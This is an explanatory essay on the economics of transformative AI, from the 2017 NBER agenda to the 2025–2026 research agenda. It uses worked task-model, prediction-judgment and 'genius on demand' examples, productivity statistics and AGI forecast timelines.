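# The economics of transformative AI: how the research agenda changed and what it must explain

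## Terms, dates and the basic economics

The economics of transformative AI, a recent branch of the economics of artificial intelligence, studies how an economy would work if machines could do most of the cognitive work that people now do, and how governments, firms and households might respond. In their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a collection of sixteen studies, the economists Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write that the question has changed from whether AI would have an economic impact to how to manage a transformation in which AI systems come close to human abilities in every cognitive domain, and perhaps pass them.

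This contrast is slightly overstated, because most contributors to the earlier research already expected AI to make society richer. That research began in September 2017, when the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, held its first conference on the economics of AI, in Toronto. The organisers asked roughly thirty leading economists to imagine themselves in 1995, just before the internet changed whole industries, and to plan research on AI for the next twenty years. The proceedings appeared in 2019 as *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*. Its editors, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, explain in their introduction that most chapters treat AI as machine learning, a tool for prediction. They also thought machines that surpass human intelligence were worth studying, but no chapter is mainly about such machines.

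The twenty-year plan had a successor within about seven years. In *Economics and AI Risk* (2023), Siegmann sketched how economists could help with the challenges of developing and deploying transformative AI. A workshop on the subject met at Asilomar, California, in March 2024. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal drew on its discussions for a draft research agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which they released that November. The final version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, came out as an NBER working paper in September 2025 and names nine "Grand Challenges", from economic growth to the transition to transformative AI. That same month, the NBER held a conference at Stanford, where the organisers asked each author to assume that very powerful AI exists and work out what follows.

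The University of Chicago Press published the conference studies as *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), and *Communications of the ACM* published the agenda in November 2026. The organisers and the economist Tom Cunningham had already released a public statement, "We Must Act Now", in July 2026. Its backers included sixteen Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

### Transformative AI and artificial general intelligence

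Holden Karnofsky wrote the usual definition of transformative AI (TAI) in 2016 for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He defined it as AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution" (as reproduced in the Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry). In their draft, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal add that the transition must take much less time than those revolutions did.

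Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. TAI is defined by its effects and AGI by its abilities, so either could exist without the other. A system that could do any intellectual task would change little if it cost too much to run or if the law kept it out of most workplaces. A system with large gaps in its abilities could still transform the economy if it were good enough at, say, scientific research. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth and existential risk, cites several writers who hold that AGI has already arrived, but adds that its transformative economic effects are still to come.

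Usage is loose, however. *The Economics of p(doom)* itself and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) both define TAI by ability, as software that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. At the other extreme, according to a survey of definitions in the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*, some authors apply the word "transformative" to modest reorganisations of single industries. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains an early complaint that authors often leave it unclear what they consider transformative, which makes their forecasts hard to compare. Two economists who disagree about whether TAI is near may mean different things by it. More exact definitions exist, but most rely on a few economic concepts, which a small example can introduce.

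### An office with ten tasks

Economists who study automation often use a task model. They describe production as a set of tasks and assume that a firm gives each one to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

In a hypothetical insurance office, settling a claim requires ten tasks, from opening the file to sending the payment. Each task takes a clerk one hour at a wage of $30, so a claim costs $300. Suppose new software can do four of the ten tasks. The office will buy it at any price below $30 a task, but the consequences depend a good deal on how much it saves per task.

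| | Clerks do all ten tasks | Software does four, at $20 each | Software does four, at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one claim | $300 | $260 | $200 |
| Clerk hours per claim | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Rise in claims per clerk hour | – | 67% | 67% |
| Rise in claims per dollar spent on clerks and software | – | 15% | 50% |
| Clerks' share of the cost | 100% | 69% | 90% |

Claims per clerk hour are the office's labour productivity. For a whole country, the usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP) per hour worked, as the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) explains. The office's labour productivity rises by 67 percent whether the software is cheap or expensive, because it leaves out the cost of the software. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The fourth row of the table measures TFP when wages and software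 prices are held constant. TFP rises a little with the expensive software and a lot with the cheap software.

Statisticians cannot observe TFP directly. They take the growth of output, subtract the part that more labour and more capital can account for, and call the remainder TFP growth:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × growth of labour) − (capital share × growth of capital)

RAND, a US research institute, describes this remainder as the best available proxy for technological progress, as distinct from capital deepening, which means giving each worker more or better equipment. Capital deepening also raises labour productivity, but it requires investment.

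The labour share in the formula is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the table's last row shows the equivalent for the office. The office's share drops from 100 to 69 percent when software at $20 takes over four tasks, but only to 90 percent when the software costs $5. Automating more tasks lowers the labour share, but making the automated tasks cheaper raises it again, because the clerks' six tasks then make up more of the bill. The national share would fall by less than the office's, because some of what the office pays for software ends up as programmers' wages. Its level also depends on definitions, such as how much of a self-employed person's income counts as pay for work.

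The economist William Baumol noticed the same pattern across whole sectors in 1967. Sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of GDP, and slow sectors come to dominate it. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to AI in the 2019 volume. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb quote their conclusion there that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Such a task is a bottleneck. If the software in the example were free and instantaneous, a claim would still cost $180, and the same clerks could settle at most 67 percent more claims than before. The limit disappears only when software can also do the tenth task.

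All this assumes that every claim needs all ten tasks in fixed proportions. The elasticity of substitution measures how far that is true. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one percent. At zero, as in the office so far, nothing can stand in for anything else. Below one, each input is hard to do without, and above one, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of another. A standard formula for output Y, given the amount x of each of the ten tasks and an elasticity σ, is

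Y = [(x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + x₁₀^ρ) / 10]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose software increases the amount of four tasks a hundredfold while clerks do the other six as before. If the elasticity is zero, output does not change. Output rises by a factor of about 1.7 if the elasticity is one half, about 21 if it is two, and about 41 if the tasks are perfect substitutes. Since the technology is the same in all four cases, the choice of elasticity largely determines the forecast, and nobody has long experience with AI from which to estimate it.

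The example has so far covered automation, in which software does a task outright. With augmentation, software speeds up work that the clerks still do. A tool that halved the time needed for four of the ten tasks would cut the clerks' hours from ten to eight, and they would still work on all ten.

Automation doesn't necessarily reduce the total demand for clerks either. Cheaper claims processing may attract more customers and so create more work on the six remaining tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in the 2019 volume, put more weight on another force, the creation of new tasks at which people are better than machines. They call the loss of old tasks to machines the displacement effect and the gain of new ones the reinstatement effect. For example, the office might give clerks two new tasks, telephoning each claimant to explain the decision and following up on complaints. It would then have twelve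 tasks, and the software's share would fall from 40 percent to 33 percent without any change in the software.

### Thresholds by ability and by outcome

One popular way to define TAI precisely is by the share of human work it can do. The investor Vinod Khosla has proposed a working definition of AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out in their draft that past automation has shaped which tasks people do. Machines have probably taken over more than 80 percent of what people did for a living in 1800, and people have moved on to other work. A threshold of this kind is therefore meaningful only with a date, such as 80 percent of the tasks that people did in 2024.

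A stricter test in the draft is the "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that could do anything a human remote worker could do. An employer could in principle hire it for an existing job without reorganising anything. The test covers all cognitive tasks, so it doesn't have to specify a percentage of them. But it leaves out physical work, and an economy with unlimited remote workers might still be short of nurses and electricians.

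Every definition based on ability also leaves out price and actual use. If software could do all ten of the office's tasks at $40 each, it would meet the strictest of these definitions, but the office would not buy it at that price. The definition in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* allows for this by saying that such machines would fully automate human labour "if implemented".

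Outcome-based definitions of transformative AI use economic statistics. One, from an Open Philanthropy report that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite in the draft, is growth in real output of at least 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the average of the industrial age. An economy growing at that rate doubles in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent growth.

The 2025 agenda has a much lower threshold. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes it, TAI is AI that raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical averages. Under the agenda's definition, this could happen through radically new goods and production processes, a change in which inputs are scarce (above all, cognitive labour becoming abundant), or new kinds of economic organisation. If TFP had been growing at 1 percent a year, the threshold would be 3 to 5 percent. With capital earning a third of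 income and growing in step with output, that would sustain growth in output per worker of about 4.5 to 7.5 percent a year. Such an economy would be growing faster than any rich country does today, but at a rate far below 30 percent.

The two thresholds can also conflict. *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes fast growth to the fact that people can build more computing hardware but cannot multiply human brains. Once hardware can do all the essential cognitive work, output growth could approach the growth rate of computing power, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. If machines do all the work, the labour share is close to zero and the capital share close to one, so if capital and output both grow at 25 percent a year, TFP growth is about zero. An economy that doubled about every three years would then fail the agenda's TFP test, unless statisticians recorded better chips as technical progress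 instead of additional capital.

Definitions by outcome have other gaps. They identify TAI only after its effects have begun, which is late for anyone who wants to prepare, and growth may speed up for reasons unrelated to AI. They also leave out who benefits, since output could rise sharply while wages fall. An alternative definition in the Centre for Future Generations' survey partly addresses this last gap. Under it, AI is transformative if it does most of the world's full-time jobs or accounts for more than half of total world wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that any one statistic can mark a sharp boundary. In the draft, they recommend tracking many together, including TFP, the labour share, the ease of replacing labour with capital, and interest rates.

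By the outcome definitions, TAI has not arrived. US labour productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity*. It grew about twice as fast from 1995 to 2004, and few people would compare even that boom to the Industrial Revolution. Growth has picked up since mid-2022, and Chad Syverson, in a paper for the same think tank (2026), considers what a lasting rise from 1.5 to 2.2 percent would mean. Such a rise would increase labour productivity growth by about half, whereas the agenda's threshold is at least a tripling of TFP growth. AI may not have started the acceleration, which began while investment in AI was still small and whose timing matches a surge in job changes and new businesses during the pandemic. Syverson adds that the longer the acceleration lasts, the more plausible AI becomes as an important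 cause.

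## AI as cheap prediction: the model behind the earlier research

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, the University of Toronto economists who edited the 2019 volume, used a narrower idea of AI than any of these definitions. They analysed it as a fall in the price of prediction, first in their book *Prediction Machines* (2018) and then more formally in a chapter of the volume.

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines prediction as using known information to generate new information. This includes forecasts, but also guesses about things that are already true, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent or whose face appears in a photograph. In the 1960s and 1970s, AI researchers mostly wrote rules for computers to follow, but by the 1980s it was clear that such systems could not cope with messy settings. People recognise a friend's face easily but can't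 explain how. Machine learning doesn't need the explanation, because it finds which patterns go with which names in a large set of labelled photographs.

A prediction is useful only as part of a decision, which also requires judgment and action. Prediction estimates which state of the world holds. Judgment, as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use the term, means working out how much each action would be worth in each state. When the price of one input falls, people use more of it, and demand rises for whatever complements it. Spreadsheets had this effect in the late 1970s, when they took over the slow work of recalculating accounts and made accountants and analysts far more productive. In their 2018 workshop slides, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb compared the falling cost of prediction with the earlier fall in the cost of arithmetic and argued that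 it would mainly make judgment more valuable.

### What a prediction is worth

An invented example shows how the theory works. A doctor must choose between medicine and an operation for a patient whose tumour is one of two equally common types, A and B. Medicine gives the patient 3 units of benefit whatever the type. The operation gives 6 units if the tumour is type A and −4 if it is type B.

If the doctor cannot tell the types apart, the operation is worth 1 on average, so every patient gets medicine, which is worth 3. Suppose software can identify the type correctly from a scan 80 percent of the time. It classifies half the patients as type A, and operating on them is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−4) = 4 on average. The other half get medicine, worth 3, so the average benefit across all patients is 3.5. Perfect software would raise that average to 4.5, because half the patients would get a benefit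 of 6 and half would get 3.

The software is therefore worth 0.5 per patient at 80 percent accuracy and 1.5 at 100 percent. The doctor would not buy the less accurate version at 1 per patient but would at 0.1. Software that is right less than 70 percent of the time is worth nothing here, because even patients it identifies as type A would do better on medicine. Above 70 percent, every ten points of accuracy add 0.5 per patient.

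So far the doctor has known what the operation is worth for each type of tumour. Economists usually assume this, but Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb do not. In their model, the decision maker knows which payoffs are possible but must spend time finding out which one belongs to which state. In the example, the operation might have different side effects for each type of tumour, and how bad they are might depend on the patient's work and wishes. For each type separately, the operation is equally likely to be worth 6 or −4 until the doctor has talked to the patient. If talking takes no time, the average benefits are as follows.

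| | Doctor does not know the tumour type | Software predicts the type perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor does not know the payoffs | 3 | 3 |
| Doctor knows the payoffs | 3.75 | 4.5 |

Perfect prediction is worth nothing without judgment. A doctor who knows that the tumour is type A, but not what the operation would mean for this patient, still expects a payoff of only 1 from operating and so prescribes medicine. Judgment has some value without prediction, because it reveals that the operation is right for a quarter of patients whichever type of tumour they have. Prediction and judgment are complements in the sense that adding prediction doubles the value of judgment, from 0.75 to 1.5.

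The full result is more qualified because judgment takes time. The model multiplies the payoff by a factor between 0 and 1, which is lower the longer judgment takes. With the numbers above, if the factor is below two thirds, judgment isn't worth the wait even when the software is perfect, so the software is worthless. Between two thirds and about 0.87, the doctor exercises judgment only when the software has narrowed the question to one type of tumour, and easier judgment makes prediction more valuable. Above 0.87, the doctor would exercise judgment with or without the software. Easier judgment then makes prediction less valuable, and the software's value falls from 0.91 to 0.75. The popular version of the theory, that cheaper prediction makes human judgment more valuable, thus holds over a middle range of difficulty. In their 2018 work, Agrawal and colleagues also distinguish noticing a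 hidden opportunity from noticing a hidden cost, and find that better prediction can raise the return to one while lowering the return to the other.

### When prediction automates the whole decision

A firm can automate a decision if someone can specify in advance what to do for every possible prediction. This explains much of the early progress with self-driving vehicles. It is fairly easy to state what a vehicle should do when a pedestrian steps into the road, but recognising the pedestrian was hard. Speed strengthens the case for automation, because a warning half a second before a crash is more useful to a machine than to a driver. *Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), a paper on the labour market, describes how the mining company Rio Tinto deployed dozens of self-driving trucks in 2016 at remote Australian mines, where unusual situations were rare and drivers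 were expensive.

If the right action depends on something nobody has written down, prediction helps the person who decides. One device predicts during brain surgery whether tissue is cancerous, with over 90 percent accuracy, so the surgeon can remove less healthy tissue and leave less of the tumour behind. Similarly, judges deciding bail predict whether a defendant will flee or commit a crime, and then weigh that risk against the harm of jail. In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, better predictions could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. The judge would still have to choose between these aims.

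The same software can take over one worker's task and help another worker. Google's Smart Reply suggests three answers to an email, and within weeks of becoming a default setting in 2018 it was producing 10 percent of all replies sent from Gmail. An executive assistant who drafts replies for a manager to approve loses that task to the software, while a receptionist who decides what to send spends less time writing.

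The chapter divides work between people and machines by how common a situation is, rather than by how complex the work is. In common situations, firms have learned the best response and can program it. In very rare ones, nobody knows anything better than a standard rule, which a machine can follow as well as a person can. People are most useful in between, where a situation is too unusual for anyone to have settled the response but common enough for software to recognise it. Better software enlarges this middle group at first, but it also gives firms a record of how people responded, from which they may learn to program the response.

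Radiology became the best-known test of the theory. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb examined a US government-sponsored list of 29 tasks in a radiologist's job and found that image recognition directly affected two of them. The other tasks included advising other doctors, performing biopsies and supervising staff. They left open whether radiologists would keep their jobs, because faster readings could mean fewer radiologists or many more scans, and other staff might be better suited to the remaining tasks. Their count depends on AI being a tool for reading images. A system that could also write the reports and advise the doctors would affect many more of the 29 tasks.

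### The productivity paradox

The prediction model describes one decision at a time, so it cannot show whether enough decisions will change to raise the productivity of a whole economy. In 2017 the statistics gave little sign that they had. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, compared this to a puzzle the economist Robert Solow posed in 1987, when computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity figures. The best software's error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell from over 30 percent in 2010 to 2.2 percent in 2017, compared with about 5 percent for people. But US labour productivity grew by only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, down from 2.8 percent from 1995 to 2004, and its growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries with comparable data.

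Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought it too early to conclude that the hopes for AI were false, as those for flying cars and for nuclear power too cheap to meter had been. By their rough estimate, US labour productivity would rise by 1.7 percent if self-driving vehicles reduced the number of drivers needed from 3.5 million to 1.5 million. It would rise by another 1 percent if AI reduced the number of call-centre workers by 60 percent. Spread over ten years, these changes would together add almost 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, less than a fifth of the slowdown since 2004. The case for optimism therefore depended on many such applications arriving together.

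Another explanation is that statisticians were missing the benefits, since people spend hours on free services that barely count in GDP. But four studies using different data and methods found that this could not be the main cause, and statisticians also missed many benefits of earlier technologies. The gains might also be real but concentrated in a few firms. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time were targeting advertisements and trading securities, where one firm's gain is partly another's loss, and the productivity gap between leading and average firms had been growing. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no proof that firms were wasting enough on this rivalry to cancel the benefits.

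They favoured a fourth explanation, delay. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through many sectors, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Such technologies tend to take decades to produce their full benefits. At least half of US factories still had no electricity in 1919, about thirty years after the country began to adopt the modern form of alternating current. Early adopters mainly saved on power. The larger gains came when managers gave each machine its own motor, which let them place machines wherever the work required and build assembly lines. Online shopping also spread slowly, from 0.2 percent of US retail sales in 1999, at the height of excitement about it, to just under 10 percent almost two decades later.

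Past productivity growth also gives some support to the idea that a slump can precede a boom. Labour productivity growth in one decade explains less than 1 percent of the variation in growth in the next. After electric motors and combustion engines arrived, US productivity growth sped up from 1915 to 1924, slowed until 1932 and then sped up again. This history shows only that a slow decade does not rule out a fast one. The delay explanation is hard to refute in the meantime, because it predicts weak growth until the gains arrive.

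### The J-curve

Delay can also make productivity look worse than it is. Suppose the insurance office from the earlier example has ten clerks and takes one of them off claims for a year to redesign its procedures and prepare old files as training data. The office settles 10 percent fewer claims in the same total hours, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The new procedures and training data are valuable, but the statistics don't count them as output. When the new procedures later speed up the work, measured productivity rises too much, because the return on this unrecorded investment is counted as technical progress.

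Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this pattern a J-curve, after the shape of the error, which first dips below zero and then climbs above it. In a simplified notation, their formula for the error is

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (s_K × g_K) − (s_I × g_I)

Here g_K is the growth rate of the stock of unrecorded capital, such as new procedures, data and training, and s_K is the income from that capital as a share of output. g_I is the growth rate of new investment in such capital, and s_I is that investment as a share of output. When a new technology arrives, investment surges from almost nothing, so the second term dominates and the statistics understate progress. Later, investment levels off while the stock is still growing, and the statistics overstate progress. Once both stop growing, the error disappears.

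For example, companies invested about $80 billion in self-driving vehicles from 2014 to 2017, when hardly anyone could yet buy a ride. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that this investment alone could have lowered measured US labour productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) later applied the same method to the whole US economy in *The Productivity J-Curve*. They estimated that true TFP was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. Most of the effect came from software, and they described the part due to AI as small but growing. The 2021 version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept the 15.9 percent estimate. These figures imply that official statistics understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year from the end of 2004 to the end of 2017, while labour productivity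 growth had dropped by 1.5 points. The two measures are not quite comparable, but hidden investment on this scale would leave most of the slowdown unexplained.

The J-curve also makes it harder to recognise transformative AI by a jump in TFP growth, as the 2025 agenda proposes to do. The jump would show up late if firms were still investing heavily in reorganisation, and it would look too large once they began to collect the returns. NBER's 2024 summary, *The Economics of Generative AI*, reported that generative AI, which produces text and images, had clear effects in laboratories and businesses, but warned that these might take longer to appear in the aggregate statistics.

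### Can machines learn judgment?

The prediction model assumes that only humans can exercise judgment. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb state this in a footnote and justify it by saying that AI at the time had no way to work out what people value, beyond simple experiments. The model also takes the list of possible states and actions as given. The doctor in the example can choose better between medicine and surgery, but a new treatment has to come from outside the model. Other chapters of the 2019 volume went further, modeling both AI in research and machines that replace workers altogether.

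Goals also come from outside the model. In his comment on the chapter, quoted in Agrawal and colleagues' introduction to the volume, the economist Andrea Prat gives the example of universities that use AI to choose students. Software trained on past records can predict an applicant's grades, but not how admitting people with high grades serves the university's long-term aims, because the records contain no measure of success in those aims.

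The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics, rejected the assumption about judgment at the 2017 conference. In his remarks, published as *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (Kahneman 2019), he renamed judgment "evaluation" and saw no reason to reserve it for humans. He argued that people are noisy, meaning that they respond differently to the same case on different occasions, and that a program could learn what a person values by observing their choices, then choose more consistently. He cited studies in which a simple equation built to imitate a clinician's predictions was more accurate than the clinician.

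This evidence is stronger for prediction than for evaluation. A clinician's forecast eventually proves right or wrong, so researchers can show that removing the noise improved it. There is no comparable test of whether someone valued an outcome correctly. A program that imitates a person's choices would also reproduce any consistent mistakes in them, and it would have little evidence about what the person would do when facing a new kind of choice. To address the first problem, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues propose in the TAI volume that algorithms act as "thought partners", helping people reach the choice they would make after full reflection instead of copying the choices they make now. Still, Kahneman had identified the weak point in the model, because if software can learn what people value from examples, judgment becomes another prediction problem.

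Language models have made this more than a theoretical possibility. In one sense they fit the prediction theory, since developers train them to predict the next piece of a text. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had already described drafting an email as prediction in their 2019 paper on jobs, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had described writing a song as predicting which notes would be popular. But a definition this broad excludes very little. If producing what a skilled person would write counts as prediction, so do drafting a legal argument, planning a project and weighing the risks and benefits of an operation. The theory then still describes how the technology works, but economists can no longer use it to tell which tasks will remain for people. In *Generative AI for Economic Research* (2023), Korinek judged that generative AI had become useful across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

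Training also goes beyond predicting text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train the model towards answers that people prefer. Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen (2024), in *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, credit the success of recent language models to this step as well as to their size. This training is close to the program that Kahneman described, except that it usually uses many people's preferences rather than one person's. The resulting model may predict well what most patients want from an operation. The doctor in the example needs to know what this patient wants, and the software can get that information only if someone provides it, either unasked or in answer to a question from the software.

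Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have since loosened their assumptions. Their 2025 paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, models AI as a tool that replaces skill in carrying out a task and that may or may not make judgment more valuable. According to its abstract, only "opportunity judgment", the ability to recognise a chance to start or improve a process, always gains from such tools. In another NBER paper, they go further and consider machines that supply "genius on demand".

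## Assuming machines that can do most cognitive work

That paper takes its premise from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei on the possible benefits of AI. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops AI systems and gains from high expectations of them. He uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to describe AI that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, engineering and writing. It could do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, and could work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It would have no body, but it could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

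Amodei assumed that such AI would arrive reasonably soon and asked what would happen in the following five to ten years. The organisers of the 2025 Stanford conference borrowed this approach along with the definition. Brynjolfsson's opening instructions, reproduced in Agrawal and colleagues' introduction to the TAI volume, asked authors to suspend disbelief and "start with the assumption that a technology like that exists".

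The results therefore describe what would follow if such machines existed, and an author can derive them without estimating how likely the machines are. Contributors relied on this premise to very different degrees. Restrepo analysed wages in an economy with AGI, and his argument does not hold without the premise. Manning and Aguirre studied which American workers would find it hardest to adapt if AI displaced them, a question that matters even if AI never comes close to what Amodei describes.

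### Genius on demand

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), the volume's first chapter, applies the premise most directly. It divides knowledge workers into two groups. Routine workers apply what people already know, as a paralegal does when answering a client's question from a similar past case. Geniuses work out new answers, as a senior lawyer does when developing a new legal theory. A manager sees how unusual each question is and decides who should answer it.

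In the model, questions lie on a line from 0 to 1, and people know the answer only to the one in the middle. The distance d from that question to a new one is therefore at most 0.5. Answers to neighbouring questions tend to be similar, but a routine worker's guess becomes less reliable as d increases. An exact answer is worth 1, and errors reduce its value:

value of a routine worker's answer = 1 − d/q, or 0 if d is greater than q

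value of a genius's answer = 1 − η × d²

The parameter q measures how much error the client can tolerate. Beyond a distance of q, a guess would do more harm than good, so routine workers decline to answer. A genius always finds the exact answer, but the effort increases with the square of the distance, at a rate set by η. Machine geniuses work the same way but have their own rate, η_AI, which Agrawal and colleagues assume is at least as high as the human one. Human geniuses are scarce, while the supply of machine geniuses is practically unlimited.

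Suppose that in a law firm q is 0.25, η is 2 for human geniuses, and η_AI is 3 for machines. The answers then have these values.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | Machine genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Before machine geniuses are available, the firm should assign its few human geniuses to questions at a distance of about 0.25, just where routine workers give up, because that is where geniuses add the most. Harder questions also go unanswered without a genius, but answering them takes more effort and so yields less. Once machine geniuses are available, the firm should assign human geniuses where they have the largest advantage over machines. That advantage is (η_AI − η) × d², which grows with distance d, so human geniuses move to the hardest questions.

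The effect on everyone else depends on how much the firm can reorganise. In the short run, Agrawal and colleagues hold the routine workers' share of questions fixed, because contracts and habits take time to change. In the long run, the manager reassigns every question. If human geniuses have time for 10 percent of the questions, the example works out as follows.

| | Before machine geniuses | Short run | Long run |
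|---|---|---|---|
| Questions for routine workers | 47% | 47% | 0% |
| Questions for human geniuses | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Questions for machine geniuses | – | 43% | 90% |
| Unanswered questions | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Average value per question | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

At first nobody loses work, because the machines take questions that used to go unanswered. In the long run, routine workers lose all their work. According to the paper's abstract, this may happen if AI comes close to human geniuses in efficiency, but the exact condition is much easier to meet. Machines replace every routine worker as long as η_AI is no higher than 1/q², which is 16 in the example. Even if machines needed eight times as much effort as human geniuses to find new answers, the paralegals would have no work. If machines were less efficient than this condition requires, they would take the easiest questions and leave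 routine workers the hardest ones those workers can manage.

The model produces that odd result because it has no wages and no price for running a machine, and a machine's effort falls to zero for questions close to the known answer. If every machine answer had a fixed cost above a paralegal's wage, the paralegals would keep the easy questions, just as the clerks in the insurance office kept their tasks if the software cost more than they did.

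Human geniuses keep the hardest questions only under the assumption that machines are less efficient at finding new answers. Amodei's more demanding definition describes AI that is more skilled than the most capable people. If machines were more efficient than humans at finding new answers (η_AI lower than η), a manager with unlimited machines would have no use for human geniuses either.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb wrote both this model and the earlier one about prediction, in which machines were less powerful and people had to work out what each outcome would be worth. In *Genius on Demand*, a right answer is worth the same for every question, so nobody has to judge payoffs. Only the manager still exercises something like judgment, by knowing how unusual a question is before anyone has answered it. The division of work also differs. In the 2019 chapter, people were most useful in moderately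 unusual situations, while machines could follow a standard rule in very rare ones, but in the new model people keep the rarest questions longest.

Agrawal and colleagues also assume that a new answer helps only with the question that prompted it. A real law firm would file the answer, and paralegals could apply it to similar questions later. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they treat AI as an independent worker, and they suggest that AI's greatest value may come from working with people, which their model excludes.

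This draft also describes the short run differently from the editors' introduction to the volume. In the introduction, geniuses are underused at first because most firms have designed their procedures so that unusual problems seldom need solving, and managers are slow to change them. In the draft, the machines have a large stock of unanswered questions to work on, and the law firm gets more than half of its total gain before it reorganises anything. An essay by Agrawal and Gans, which Wladawsky-Berger summarised in March 2026, is closer to the introduction. They expect that the supply of genius-level AI may at first exceed demand, and that firms will need pilots and audits to learn which of its proposals work in practice. This account seems more realistic, and it implies a smaller short-run gain than the law firm example does.

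### What would still be scarce

The economist Luis Garicano, who wrote the published comment on the chapter, thinks the argument is incomplete. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) argues that the reasoning that nobody will hire a person when a machine is cheaper holds the rest of the economy fixed. He thinks economists should also ask what is scarce once AI is everywhere, because whoever owns the scarce thing gets paid.

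His model contains people, problems and compute (the hardware that runs AI). If there are more worthwhile problems than compute can handle, compute has a price, and people have jobs because each problem they solve saves compute. If there is more than enough compute and AI can work without human help, compute is free. Everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, and most income goes to the owners of the problems, such as firms with clients. If there is more than enough compute but each problem still requires a person, perhaps to take responsibility, human time is the scarce input. All income then goes to workers, and their wages become more equal.

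Garicano places radiology in this last group. He reported in September 2025 that demand for radiologists and their pay were at record highs, although software had beaten them on some image-reading tests by 2017. Unusual cases and legal liability kept a doctor involved in every case.

The number of problems can also grow. Somebody has to turn a vague need into a task AI can attempt, by specifying it, supplying data and checking the result. Suppose a solved problem is worth 1 and AI solves 80 percent of those it attempts. If preparing a task costs 0.5, each new task yields an average surplus of 0.3, and entrepreneurs keep creating tasks until compute is scarce again. If preparation costs 0.9, they stop. Garicano concludes that mass redundancy occurs only if AI is autonomous, there is more compute than the available problems can use, and new problems are expensive to prepare.

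This is a useful correction because it identifies things governments and firms can influence, such as liability rules and access to data. Garicano shows that wages stay above zero, but people might not be able to live on them. A worker whose value lies in saving compute earns little if compute is cheap. AI might also take over the specifying and checking. That would make new problems cheaper to prepare, as Garicano wants, but it would remove some of the jobs that preparation now provides.

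### Why economists took the premise seriously

Forecasts changed quickly in the early 2020s. In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Metaculus, an online platform that combines many people's predictions, including predictions of when someone will develop a general AI system. The draft describes this as a system that can outperform most humans at a broad set of cognitive and physical tasks.

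| Date of forecast | Median date for general AI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 2062 |
| 2022 | 2042 |
| Late 2024 | 2032 |

By late 2024, a quarter of the forecasters expected such a system by 2027. In October 2024, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in January 2026 that it might arrive within one to two years.

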